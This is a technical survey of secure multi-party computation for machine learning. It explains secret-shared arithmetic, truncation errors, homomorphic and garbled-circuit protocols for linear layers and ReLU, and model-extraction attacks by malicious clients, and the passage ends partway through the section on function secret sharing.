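# Secure multi-party computation for machine learning training and inference

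## The parties, the guarantee and arithmetic on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs so that each learns only the agreed output. Andrew Yao (1986) and Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson (1987) published the founding work, and researchers have since adapted the idea to training and running neural networks.

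Suppose a hospital has trained a convolutional neural network to find tumours in scans, and a patient at another clinic wants the network's prediction for a scan. If the patient uploads the scan, the hospital sees it. If the hospital sends out the network, it reveals the weights learned in training and perhaps traces of the patient records used to train it. With MPC, the patient and the hospital run the network jointly. The patient receives the prediction, the hospital learns nothing about the scan, and the weights stay with the hospital.

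### Who takes part

*Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* (Liu, Juuti and colleagues, 2017) introduces a protocol for this pair, a client with an input and a model owner with a trained network. The paper also gives further reasons for an owner not to hand out copies of the model. Updating a model becomes harder once clients have downloaded it, and a spammer with a copy of the spam filter can test messages until one gets through.

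Training often involves more parties. Several hospitals may want one model built from all their records, but it is impractical for each of them to stay online throughout. In *SecureML* (2017), Mohassel and Zhang had the data owners split their records into secret shares, random-looking numbers that add up to the hidden value, and send one share of each value to each of two servers. The owners can then go offline. Privacy depends on the servers being non-colluding, meaning that they do not pool their shares. An attacker who controls one server and any number of data owners learns only those owners' data and the final model. The servers might represent two groups of data owners, or sit in two countries under separate administrators. Predictions can use the same arrangement. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), Pentyala, Golob and colleagues had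 a drug company split a secret molecule between two servers that score how strongly it binds to a protein.

A third arrangement uses three servers, of which at most one may be corrupt. Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle (2025) work mainly in this setting in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of fixed-point methods. An honest majority makes several operations more efficient, especially comparisons. However, any two of the servers could open the data together, so the data owner has to trust that no two will collude.

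Protocols also differ in what they assume a corrupt party may do. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. Guarding against malicious parties requires extra checks, such as authentication codes, which add computation and communication. Most work on secure inference, including the two-party systems above, assumes semi-honest parties, which is a strong assumption about anonymous clients of a paid service. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues also use a four-server protocol that withstands one malicious server.

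### What stays hidden and what does not

Cryptographers define the guarantee by comparing the protocol with an imaginary trusted party who collects all the inputs, computes the function and returns the outputs. A protocol is secure if a corrupt party could have produced everything it saw in the real run from its own input and output alone.

This guarantee covers the patient's scan and the hospital's weights, but usually not the network's architecture. In MiniONN, the client may learn the sizes of the weight matrices and which activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) the network uses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's owner add dummy layers to disguise these details. Input sizes also leak, so Pentyala and colleagues pad every molecule to a fixed length. The servers then see only the padded length and the number of molecules in a batch.

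Predictions leak information about the model and its training data, and MPC cannot prevent this because the parties agreed to reveal the predictions. A client who sends enough queries may be able to build a near-copy of the model (model extraction), recover features of the training data (model inversion) or find out whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference). Liu and colleagues respond that the model owner can limit each client's requests, which slows or bounds the leak. For training, Mohassel and Zhang point to differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that a released model reveals little about any one record. This combines easily with MPC because the servers can add the noise directly to the shares. Both remedies are partial, since clients can get around a per-client limit by pooling their answers, and differential privacy protects the training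 records but not the weights.

### Adding and multiplying shares

All arithmetic on additive shares is modulo a fixed number, often 2^64 in practical systems because 64-bit processors already discard overflow. This example uses 100, which is easier to follow by hand. To share x = 7, the patient draws a random number, say 52, for server 0 and gives server 1 the difference, 7 − 52 = −45, which is 55 modulo 100. Each share alone is uniformly random whatever the secret is, so neither server learns anything about x from its own share.

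The servers can add secret values without exchanging messages. Suppose they also hold y = 6 as (81, 25). Each server adds its own two shares modulo 100, which gives 33 and 80, and these add to 113, or 13 modulo 100. Multiplying by a public constant needs no messages either, because each server multiplies its own share by the constant. To add a public constant, one server adds it to its share and the other leaves its share unchanged.

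Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product (x0 + x1)(y0 + y1) contains the cross terms x0·y1 and x1·y0, and no server holds both factors of either. The standard solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a Beaver triple: shares of random numbers a and b and of their product ab, prepared in advance. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, does the same with b and y, and sends both results to the other. This exchange opens two differences, d = x − a and e = y − b. Both servers now know them, but the random a and b act as masks, so x and y stay hidden. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

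xy = ab + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Each server can now compute its share of the right-hand side alone, with server 0 adding the public term d·e. With a = 13 and b = 29, the product ab is 377, or 77 modulo 100:

| Value | Server 0 | Server 1 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 52 | 55 | 7 |
| y | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| a | 40 | 73 | 13 |
| b | 90 | 39 | 29 |
| ab | 8 | 69 | 77 |
| d = x − a (opened) | 12 | 82 | 94 |
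| e = y − b (opened) | 91 | 86 | 77 |
| xy | 86 | 56 | 42 |

Server 0 computes 8 + 94·90 + 77·40 + 94·77 = 18,786 and keeps 86. Server 1 computes 69 + 94·39 + 77·73 = 9,356 and keeps 56. The two shares add to 142, which is 42 modulo 100, the right answer.

Each multiplication takes one round of messages, in which each server sends two numbers, and uses up one triple. If the servers reused a to mask a second secret, the difference between the two opened numbers would equal the difference between the two secrets.

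### Three further tools

Sums and products are enough to compute a network's linear layers, but not, for example, to test whether a hidden number is negative, because neither server can tell the sign from its own share. Protocols use older tools for such tests and for making the triples.

In oblivious transfer (OT), a sender holds two messages, a receiver gets one of them, and the sender does not learn which. A single transfer requires slow public-key operations, but OT extension turns a small batch of transfers into millions using fast symmetric-key cryptography. In 2017, Mohassel and Zhang estimated about a million transfers per second. Two servers can use oblivious transfer to multiply their numbers. One server uses each bit of its number to choose between a random value and that value plus a shifted copy of the other server's number. The drawback is heavy network traffic, since a single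 64-bit product takes 64 transfers.

A garbled circuit is an encrypted Boolean circuit. The party that prepares it assigns two random strings to each wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and uses them to encrypt every gate's truth table. The other party obtains the strings for its own input bits by oblivious transfer and evaluates the gates, seeing only one string per wire, which doesn't reveal the bit it stands for. Garbled circuits can find the sign of a secret-shared number efficiently. The circuit adds the two shares and outputs the top bit, using a number of gates proportional to the length of the numbers. Garbled circuits are inefficient for multiplication because the gate count grows with the square of the length.

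Linearly homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known constants without decrypting them. To compute shares of a cross term x0·y1, server 1 encrypts y1 and sends it to server 0, which multiplies the ciphertext by x0, adds a random mask and sends the result back. Server 1 decrypts it, and the two servers then hold shares of the product. This method sends a modest amount of data but requires heavy computation. Multiplying two encrypted numbers requires fully homomorphic encryption or a levelled scheme, which permits only a limited number of operations. In Mohassel and Zhang's tests, oblivious transfer moved far more data than homomorphic encryption to make the same triples but still finished sooner on a fast local network. It was considerably slower over a long-distance link, while homomorphic encryption took nearly the same time on both networks.

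### Work before the input arrives

A Beaver triple does not depend on the secrets it will later mask, so the parties can make triples in a preprocessing (or offline) phase, before anyone knows the input. The online phase then requires only light arithmetic and short messages.

Who makes the triples affects the trust model. The two servers can make them using homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, which is slow but adds no new party. Pentyala and colleagues use a dealer, who never sees an input but must generate the randomness honestly and not collude with either server. They note that a two-party protocol could replace the dealer but would require more work offline. Mohassel and Zhang also tried having the data owners supply the triples along with their data. This is much faster, but a data owner who colludes with one server could reconstruct the model's coefficients during training,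 so the scheme has to rule out such collusion.

Published speeds may not cover both phases. For example, the 2026 iDASH competition, in which Pentyala and colleagues won the secure-inference track, timed only the online phase.

### Fractions and truncation

Neural networks compute with fractions, but shares are whole numbers. Floating-point arithmetic is possible under MPC but very slow. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues cite a leading protocol that needs 49 rounds of messages for one addition. Most systems instead use fixed-point numbers, which means they multiply each fraction by a fixed power of two and store the result as an integer. With 16 fractional bits, 1.5 becomes 1.5 × 2^16 = 98,304. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, so −5 modulo 256 is 251.

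Multiplying two such numbers doubles the number of fractional bits from 16 to 32. The parties must truncate the results, dropping the surplus bits after each product or so, or the numbers soon outgrow the modulus. Before *SecureML*, protocols either used a very large modulus to hold the growing numbers or did each multiplication in a Boolean circuit. Mohassel and Zhang showed that each server can truncate its own share without sending anything. Server 0 cuts the last 16 bits off its share. Server 1 negates its share, cuts off the last 16 bits, and negates the result.

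This works because the two shares of a small positive secret nearly always add up to the secret plus the modulus, and server 1's double negation removes the extra modulus, leaving a rounding error of at most one in the last bit. Occasionally the shares add up to the secret without wrapping round, and the result is badly wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues give an example modulo 256 in *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2025). The secret is 75, and cutting four bits should give 4. The servers get 5 from shares 245 and 86, which is harmless, but from shares 43 and 32 they get 244, which stands for −12.

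Mohassel and Zhang showed that if the modulus is 2^l and the secret has absolute value below 2^lx, the truncated result is off by at most one in the last bit, except with probability 2^(lx+1−l). For l = 64 and lx = 32, that probability is 2^−31, or about one in two billion. Their example is a linear regression with batches of 128 records, 784 features and 1,000 iterations. It needs (128 + 784) × 1,000 = 912,000 truncations, so the chance of any large error during training is at most 912,000 / 2^31, or about 1 in 2,400. The paper rounds this to around 2^−12, or 1 in 4,096, which is somewhat too low. Mohassel and Zhang add that one failure would corrupt one feature of one record, which should barely affect the trained model. In their experiments on two datasets, the accuracy matched that of plaintext training.

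### Where the method breaks

The bound holds for two servers when the numbers are small enough, and Pentyala and colleagues still use local truncation in 2026. It does not hold for three shares, because their sum may wrap around the modulus once or twice and a server cannot tell how many times. *BLAZE* (2020), a three-server system, therefore uses a fix from an earlier protocol, ABY3. The servers prepare shares of a random number r and of its truncated version, reveal the secret minus r, truncate that public number, and add back the truncated r.

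*High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes a training run with more than 7 billion secure multiplications, enough to make failures a practical concern. At *SecureML*'s settings, the formula would allow about three large errors in that many truncations. The genome team reduced the number of truncations by postponing each one until it was unavoidable.

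The more damaging criticism concerns how researchers measured accuracy. Piranha, a 2022 platform for running MPC on graphics processors, recommended 26 fractional bits with a 64-bit modulus. Zhou and colleagues observed that with 5 further bits for the integer part, a product fills 62 of the 64 bits, and by the formula it can then fail up to half the time. Piranha's published accuracy was still good because its code used a fixed number where the protocol calls for a random mask, so the large errors never appeared. When Zhou and colleagues restored the randomness and reran the tests, the accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, fell from 88.31% to 10.60% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would score about 10%, since CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. Security also depends on the masks being random, so the configuration originally tested would not be safe to deploy.

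Zhou and colleagues propose truncating both factors before multiplying them, which brought VGG16's accuracy back to 88.29%. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues show that this is equivalent to using half as many fractional bits from the start, in this case 13 instead of 26. Zhou and colleagues also propose using a smaller modulus for the truncated shares. In the example above, −12 and 4 are the same number modulo 16, so the large error disappears. The result then has a smaller range, which suits a sign test better than a long chain of multiplications.

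Other repairs remove the large error by sending more messages. In the three-server setting, ABY3's method sends one number and takes one round per truncation. A method by Dalskov and colleagues that needs only one spare bit sends ten numbers over three rounds, which Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues reduced to five numbers, three of them in preprocessing, and one round. Exact truncation also removes the last-bit error, but it runs Boolean circuits whose rounds grow with the logarithm of the number length. Whether exact truncation is worth the extra rounds depends on the modulus. With 64 bits, AlexNet, an older image network, stayed within 1% of plaintext accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5 to 23 fractional bits under probabilistic truncation and 5 to 27 under exact truncation. With 32 bits, the range shrank to 6 or 7 for probabilistic truncation and 5 to 11 for exact truncation. Liu, Xie and Yu (2024)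 instead use a Mersenne prime, which is one less than a power of two, as the modulus to make truncation and comparison efficient. However, processors have no native instructions for arithmetic modulo a prime, which Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues consider a significant overhead.

The security proofs are also disputed. *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reported a "hidden security issue" in many probabilistic truncation protocols. A proof compares the real protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted party rounds up or down at random, independently of everything else. In the real protocols, the mask that hides the secret also determines the rounding, so the two versions do not match and the proof fails. To avoid this, some later systems draw separate randomness or use exact truncation, which makes them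 slower.

Santos, Mouris and colleagues, in *Curl* (2024), argued that the definition was at fault. They wrote a new ideal version of probabilistic truncation and proved that an efficient existing protocol meets it. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues take this to show that all the earlier schemes are secure, and *LRD-MPC* (2026) also cites a proof under a modified ideal version when it adopts probabilistic truncation. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues' reading goes a little further than the proof. Santos and colleagues name two protocols that it covers, and they work in the stand-alone model, which considers a protocol running by itself. *SecureML* used a stricter model that allows many protocols to run side by side.

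## Matrix products and convolutions on hidden data

Each multiplication of two hidden numbers uses up one Beaver triple. A fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs, tiny by current standards, forms 784 × 128 = 100,352 products for a single image. If two servers handled each product separately, they would use up 100,352 triples and each send twice that many numbers. They would also mask each input 128 times, because it appears in 128 of the products. Much of the progress on linear layers has come from masking or encrypting each number only once, however many products it appears in.

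### Triples for whole matrices

In *SecureML*, Mohassel and Zhang replaced the numbers in a Beaver triple with matrices. To multiply secret-shared matrices A and B, the servers use shares of random matrices U and V, which have the same shapes as A and B, and of the product UV. They open E = A − U and F = B − V, and each server computes its share of

AB = UV + E·V + U·F + E·F.

Suppose A is a batch of 128 images with 784 pixels each and B holds the weights of the next layer. The product takes about 12.8 million multiplications. With a separate triple for each multiplication, each server would send 25.7 million numbers. With a matrix triple, it sends only its shares of E and F, a total of 200,704 numbers.

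Training allows a further saving because the data stay the same while the model changes. The servers mask the whole training set once and use the same opened difference in every epoch (a full pass through the data). Reusing these masks is safe because each one always covers the same record. The model's coefficients change at every step and get a fresh mask each time. For linear regression on n records with d features, in batches of b over k epochs, each server sends nd(1 + k/d + k/b) numbers. With 784 features, batches of 128 and three epochs, that is 1.03 times the size of the data. Each server computes four matrix products per step, about twice the online work of plaintext training, which computes two. In a network with hidden layers, only the first layer's input stays fixed, so the servers have to mask the other layers' inputs afresh at each step.

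Making the triples still takes a lot of computation. With linearly homomorphic encryption, matrix triples cut the encryptions per server from 200,704 to 912 for each step with a batch of 128. But they do not reduce the number of multiplications under encryption, and in *SecureML* each of these handles a single number.

Liu and colleagues reduced that count for predictions in MiniONN. Their server knows the weights, so only the client's input needs a mask. Before the input x exists, the client picks a random vector r. For each row w of the weight matrix, the two parties prepare a dot-product triple, which gives the server a number u and the client a number v such that u + v = w·r. Online, the client sends x − r and the server computes w·(x − r) + c + u, where c is the layer's constant (bias) term. The client keeps v as its share, and the two shares add up to w·x + c.

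To prepare u and v, they used an encryption scheme that packs 4,096 numbers into separate slots of one ciphertext. A single operation on the ciphertext then acts on every slot at once. The 100,352 weights of the example layer fill 25 ciphertexts, which gives the following counts for one dot-product triple per row:

| Operation | SecureML's method | MiniONN |
|---|---|---|
| Encryptions | 784 | 25 |
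| Homomorphic multiplications | 100,352 | 25 |
| Ciphertexts sent | 912 | 50 |
| Decryptions | 128 | 25 |

These counts assume that the client encrypts copies of its own vector. In the actual protocol, the server encrypts the weights instead, and it can send them once and use them for all later predictions. The number of multiplications is the same either way.

A dot product also requires adding up the slots, which MiniONN does after decryption. The party with the key decrypts the masked products and adds them in the clear, while the other party adds up its masks. This is simple, but the other party has to send back all 25 ciphertexts even though the layer has only 128 outputs.

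### Encrypting the input itself

In *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018), the client encrypts its image and the server multiplies the ciphertext by the weights online, instead of using triples for the linear layers. To shorten its reply, the server sums the slots under encryption and packs the outputs together.

Addition and multiplication work slot by slot, so to add slot 1 to slot 2, the server must first rotate the ciphertext to align them. In the 2018 tests, an addition took 5 microseconds, a multiplication by known weights 10, and a rotation 268. Rotation is slow because it changes the key needed to decrypt the ciphertext, and the server then has to switch the ciphertext back to the original key. To do this, it splits the ciphertext into pieces and runs each through a number-theoretic transform, a version of the fast Fourier transform for whole numbers. If the server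 needs several rotations of the same ciphertext, it can do most of this work once, and each rotation then takes about 35 microseconds.

The obvious way to multiply a matrix by an encrypted vector is to process one row at a time. The server multiplies the row and the vector element by element, rotates a copy of the result by half its length, and adds the copy to the original. It repeats this with a quarter of the length, then an eighth, and so on until one slot holds the total. For 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs, this takes ten rotations per row, or 1,280 in all, and produces 128 ciphertexts.

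An older method by Shai Halevi and Victor Shoup arranges the weights by diagonals instead. For a 3-by-3 matrix, the server computes

(w00, w11, w22) × (v0, v1, v2)
+ (w01, w12, w20) × (v1, v2, v0)
+ (w02, w10, w21) × (v2, v0, v1),

multiplying slot by slot. The first slot collects w00·v0 + w01·v1 + w02·v2, which is the first output, and the other two slots collect the other outputs. The server only ever rotates the input, so the rotations share their preparation, and the outputs arrive in one ciphertext. Gazelle's hybrid method lengthens the diagonals to fill the ciphertext and finishes with a few rotate-and-add steps. On the 1,024-by-128 example, the row method took 880 milliseconds, the diagonal method 192, and the hybrid, with 67 rotations, 16.

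A convolution slides a small filter across an image and takes a dot product at each position. For a 3-by-3 filter, the server makes eight rotated copies of the packed image, which together with the original give one copy for each position in the filter. It multiplies each copy by the corresponding filter weight and adds the results. Zeros in the weight vectors remove pixels that have wrapped round the edge. With several channels in a ciphertext, the server can rotate either the inputs or the partial results. Rotating the partial results was usually faster, taking 704 milliseconds against 767 for a 3-by-3 convolution with 128 input and 128 output channels on 16-by-16 images. For 1-by-1 filters, rotating the inputs was slightly faster.

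Every ciphertext contains random noise, which grows with each operation and eventually makes decryption fail. Gazelle removes this noise after each linear layer. The server adds a random mask and returns the ciphertext, and the client decrypts it, which leaves the two parties with additive shares. After a garbled circuit computes the activation function, the client encrypts its new share afresh for the next layer.

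The noise also caused a security problem because it depends on the server's weights. A client who decrypts the result should learn only the masked output, but the noise could also reveal something about the linear layers. Researchers later found that Gazelle's implementation did not rule out this leak. Larger encryption parameters fix the problem by leaving room for the server to add enough fresh random noise to hide the original noise. They also make ciphertexts bigger and operations slower, so the 2018 timings understate how long a secure version would take.

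### Moving the encryption before the query

*Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) kept the combination of homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits but moved the encryption for linear layers into preprocessing. For a layer with weight matrix M, the protocol has two stages.

1. Before the input is known, the client picks a random vector r, encrypts it and sends it to the server. The server picks a random s, computes Mr − s under encryption and returns the result. The client decrypts it and stores Mr − s.
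2. Once the client has its input x, it sends x − r. The server computes M(x − r) + s. The two parties now hold shares of the output, because (Mr − s) + M(x − r) + s = Mx.

If M = (2, 3) and x = (4, 5), with all arithmetic modulo 100, the answer should be 2·4 + 3·5 = 23. In preprocessing, the client picks r = (60, 71) and the server picks s = 48. Then Mr = 120 + 213 = 333, and the client stores 333 − 48 = 285, or 85 modulo 100. Online, the client sends x − r = (−56, −66), which is (44, 34) modulo 100. The server computes 2·44 + 3·34 + 48 = 238 and keeps 38. The shares 85 and 38 add up to 123, which is 23 modulo 100.

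The algebra is the same as MiniONN's, except that here the server draws the random number that splits the result. In the online phase, the server computes one ordinary matrix product per layer, without encryption. The activation step must then output the next layer's input masked with that layer's r, so that it matches the stored values.

Each prediction needs a fresh r, so the homomorphic work must still be done for every prediction. A hospital that receives scans in the daytime could do that work overnight. A service with constant demand has no idle hours, so its capacity depends on how fast it can do both phases.

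### A third server

With three servers, at most one of them corrupt, multiplication needs neither encryption nor triples. ABY3 and *FALCON* (2020) use replicated shares. The data owner splits x into three numbers that add up to it and gives each server a different two. A second value y is shared the same way. For any share of x and any share of y, some server holds both, so the servers can compute every cross term of xy locally.

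For example, split x = 7 into (52, 31, 24) and y = 6 into (81, 10, 15), again modulo 100. The first server holds the first two shares of each and computes 52·81 + 52·10 + 31·81 = 7,243, or 43. The second holds the last two and computes 31·10 + 31·15 + 24·10 = 1,015, or 15. The third holds the last and the first and computes 24·15 + 24·81 + 52·15 = 3,084, or 84. These add up to 142, which is 42 modulo 100. Each server then masks its result with a random number, chosen so that the three masks cancel out, and sends it to one neighbour to restore the replicated form. In a dot product, each server adds up all its terms before sending anything, so the traffic depends on the number of outputs, not the number of multiplications.

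*CrypTFlow* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced Porthos, a protocol in which two servers hold additive shares and a third supplies matrix triples. Porthos builds on an earlier system, SecureNN, which turned each convolution into a matrix product by writing out the patch of image under every filter position as a row. With an f-by-f filter, most pixels appear in f² rows, and SecureNN masked and sent each copy separately. In Porthos, the two servers mask the image before writing out the rows, reveal the masked image to each other, and then each write out the rows locally.

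Convolving a one-channel m-by-m image with an f-by-f filter gives an output with q = m − f + 1 pixels on each side. SecureNN sends 2q²f² + 2f² + q² ring elements, which here are 64-bit numbers, and Porthos sends 2m² + 2f² + q². In both formulas, the first term is for the masked image, the second for the masked filter, and the third for a share of the triple that the helper sends. With m = 224 and f = 7, q is 218, so SecureNN sends about 4.70 million elements (37.6 megabytes) and Porthos about 0.15 million (1.2 megabytes). Replicated shares would need about 0.14 million, since each of the three servers sends one number per output pixel.

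The saving is smaller for the 3-by-3 filters common in later networks. By the paper's formula for several channels, the number of elements for a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 56-by-56 images falls from 3.62 million to 0.66 million, a factor of about 5.5 instead of 32.

Systems with more servers can also pack several secrets into one share. In packed secret sharing, each server's share is a point on a polynomial that encodes several secrets, so multiplying two shares multiplies all the corresponding secrets in one operation. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) applies this to neural networks. The standard construction needs at least 2(t + k) − 1 servers to multiply k packed secrets while hiding them from any t colluding servers, which is 11 servers for four secrets and two colluders.

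### Clients and servers who cheat

The two-party protocols above assume that the client follows the rules. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that lets a malicious client recover the model's weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only predictions.

The attack works because the client holds a share of every intermediate result and can change it. Suppose one unit of the network produces −12, which is 88 modulo 100, and the client's share is 60 and the server's is 28. ReLU should turn −12 into 0, but the client adds 30 to its share and enters 90. The garbled circuit computes on 90 + 28 = 118, or 18 modulo 100, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The client then subtracts 30 from its share of the result, which restores −12. By doing this at every ReLU, the client reduces the network to a linear system, which it can solve for the weights.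 In the slides for their conference talk, Lehmkuhl and colleagues list SecureML, MiniONN, Gazelle and Delphi among the protocols affected. They report that the attack recovers weights exactly and that the number of queries grows with the number of parameters, not with the depth.

*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) attacked each layer independently. On ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters, the attack needed fewer than 50 queries per parameter on average, with an average error below 0.03%. At close to 50 queries per parameter, copying the whole network could take some 500 million queries, so limiting each client's requests would still be useful, though it would protect a small network much less.

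Muse builds on Delphi to guard against a malicious client, but still assumes a semi-honest server. The server attaches an authentication code to the client's shares of the linear layers, so a client who alters a share cannot produce a matching code. Garbled circuits already stop the client from tampering during evaluation, but the client obtains the strings for its circuit inputs through oblivious transfer, which cannot by itself check that those inputs are correct. Lehmkuhl and colleagues replaced plain oblivious transfer with a protocol that releases the strings only if the client's shares pass the authentication check.

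Muse's online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of the equivalent semi-honest protocol and uses 1.4 times as much communication. Preprocessing adds more overhead. On a CIFAR-10 network it took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's, and according to the slides the communication overhead is a factor of 20. Later systems reduced this overhead. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues followed Muse with SIMC in 2022, and *SIMC 2.0* (2022) shrank SIMC's garbled circuits by about two thirds and ran whole models 2.3 to 4.3 times faster. All three systems defend only against the client.

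In the three-server setting, Porthos keeps the inputs private even if one server is malicious, provided that none of the servers sees the output, but the malicious server can still corrupt the prediction. *FALCON* has a mode that also protects the result against one malicious server. Replicated shares make cheating easier to detect because two servers hold each share. When the servers open a value, each receives the share it lacks from both of the others and stops if the copies differ. Products need a further check because a cheating server can send a wrong result that no other server has computed. This check adds computation and traffic to every linear layer.

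Kumar and colleagues used trusted hardware instead. In their technique, Aramis, each party computes its protocol messages inside a chip that can prove which program it is running and sign the output. The other parties accept only messages with a valid signature, so a corrupt party cannot depart from the protocol unnoticed. The chip doesn't have to keep any data secret, so Aramis requires less of the hardware than most combinations of MPC and secure hardware do. In their 2019 tests, its running-time overhead over the semi-honest protocols ranged from 25% to a factor of three. It works with two parties as well as three. If an attacker extracts a chip's signing key, however, the party using that chip can sign any message, and only the semi-honest guarantee remains.

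*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) adds a helper party, rather than special hardware, to protect convolutional networks against malicious behaviour, so its users have to decide whom to trust as the helper.

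## Activation functions: exact protocols, approximations and accuracy

A convolutional network applies an activation function to every number passed between its linear layers, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. To compute ReLU on shares, the servers have to find the sign of a number that neither can see. Suppose the shares are added modulo 100, with 50 to 99 representing −50 to −1. If server 0 holds 60 and server 1 holds 52, the secret is 12. If server 1 holds 28 instead, the secret is −12. Server 0's share is 60 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the sign, and neither does server 1's share on its own.

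Max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest number in each small window, has the same difficulty. The larger of a and b is b + ReLU(a − b), so a 2-by-2 window takes three comparisons. Mean pooling is much easier because each server can add up its own shares. In *Interflow*, Totonchi Asl, Nouri and colleagues (2026) found that comparison accounted for about 97% of the overhead of both ReLU and max pooling in Cheetah, a two-party system from 2022.

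### Garbled circuits

In MiniONN, the client and the server feed their shares into a garbled circuit. The circuit adds the shares, replaces a negative sum with 0, and gives the server the result minus a random number r that the client chose. The client keeps r as its own share. If the secret is 12 and r is 35, the server receives 12 − 35 = −23, which is 77 modulo 100. If the secret is −12, it receives 0 − 35 = −35, or 65. The result can go straight into the next linear layer because r is the mask already prepared for that layer. For max pooling, Liu and colleagues used a circuit that outputs the largest number in the window, masked in the same way.

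Mohassel and Zhang compute less of ReLU inside the circuit, which outputs only shares of the sign bit. The servers then use oblivious transfer to multiply that bit by the input. The sign bit is also the derivative of ReLU, so the servers can reuse it in training when they update the weights.

The drawback is the amount of communication. Mohassel and Zhang count 63 AND gates for adding two 64-bit shares. Each gate requires 256 bits at the usual security level, so the servers exchange about 2 kilobytes to find the sign of one 64-bit number, excluding the strings for the circuit's inputs.

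### Comparison by oblivious transfer

*CrypTFlow2* (2020) introduced a more efficient two-party sign test, which Cheetah and many later systems adopted. Each server splits its share into the top bit and the remaining bits. The sign of the secret depends on the two top bits and the carry from adding the remaining bits. The secret is negative if an odd number of these three bits are 1.

For example, the shares 200 and 68 add up to 12 modulo 256. Their top bits are 1 and 0, and the remaining parts, 72 and 68, add up to 140. This is at least 128, so the carry is 1. Two of the three bits are 1, an even number, so the secret is positive. With shares 200 and 44, the top bits are the same, but the remaining parts add up to 116, so the carry is 0. Now only one of the three bits is 1, so the secret is negative (244, or −12).

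Each server knows its own top bit, so the servers only need to compute the carry together. There is a carry if 72 is greater than 127 − 68 = 59. Server 0 knows 72 and server 1 knows 59, so comparing them is Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth.

*TAMI-MPC* (Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the protocol cuts each 32-bit number into eight chunks of 4 bits. For each chunk, one server, the sender, prepares an answer for each of the 16 values the other might hold, and the other picks one by oblivious transfer. The eight chunks take 128 messages, whereas preparing an answer for every possible 32-bit number would take about 4.3 billion. The sender masks each answer with a random bit and keeps that bit, which leaves the two servers with shares of the answer.

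The servers then merge the chunks in pairs. A number is larger if its upper chunk is larger, or if the upper chunks are equal and its lower chunk is larger. Each merge takes two secure bit multiplications, and merging all eight chunks takes three levels, with one round per level. *SecONNds* (2025) describes the remaining step for ReLU, which uses two more transfers to multiply the shared sign bit by the shared number.

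According to *Efficient ML Models for Practical Secure Inference* (2022), CrypTFlow2 produces the same output as the plaintext program, bit for bit. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from storing the network in fixed-point numbers, not from the protocol.

On a slow network, the rounds of merging cause much of the delay. TAMI-MPC merges all the chunks in one round by preparing shares of many products of random bits during preprocessing. It uses trusted hardware at both parties to make these shares without heavy network traffic. The hardware is not used once the input arrives, but an attacker who broke into it during preprocessing could learn the masks.

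### A third server

*SecureNN* (Wagh, Gupta and Chandran, 2019) used a third server to avoid both garbled circuits and oblivious transfer. Its method relies on doubling a number modulo an odd number, which moves the number's sign into its last bit. For example, working modulo 101, let 51 to 100 represent the negative numbers. Doubling 12 gives 24, which is even. Doubling −12, stored as 89, gives 178, or 77 modulo 101, which is odd.

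The first two servers double their shares locally, which gives them shares of a hidden value y. They now need the last bit of y. The third server picks a random number x and gives them shares of x and of each bit of x. They open r = y + x, which reveals nothing about y because x is random. If the addition did not wrap round the modulus, the last bit of y is the XOR of the last bits of r and x. If it did wrap, that bit is flipped. For example, with modulus 101, y = 77 and x = 60, r is 137 − 101 = 36. Both 36 and 60 are even, but the sum wrapped round, so y is odd and the original number is negative.

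The sum wraps round exactly when x is greater than r. Since r is public, the servers only have to compare it with x, which is hidden but whose bits they already hold as secret shares. The third server helps with the comparison but sees only a masked answer. This takes at most an eighth of the communication of a garbled circuit. The linear layers use the modulus 2^64, so the protocol first converts the shares to the odd modulus 2^64 − 1, which requires another comparison.

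*FALCON* combines ideas from SecureNN and ABY3 but needs fewer rounds and less traffic. It adds an efficient protocol for batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs during training. At prediction time the scaling factors are fixed, so batch normalization reduces to a multiplication and an addition.

### Function secret sharing

All these protocols compare hidden numbers bit by bit or chunk by chunk while the client waits. Function secret sharing moves most of that work into preprocessing. A dealer picks a random mask r and gives each of the two servers a share of r and a key that encodes that server's part of the sign test. Once the input x arrives, the servers combine their shares to reveal x + r. Each server then applies its key to x + r to get a share of the test's result.

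The simplest key is a table. If r = 35 and arithmetic is modulo 100, the dealer writes a table of 100 rows in which row c contains 1 if c − 35 is non-negative and 0 otherwise, then splits every entry into two shares. If x = 12, the servers open x + r = 47, look up row 47, and hold shares of 1.

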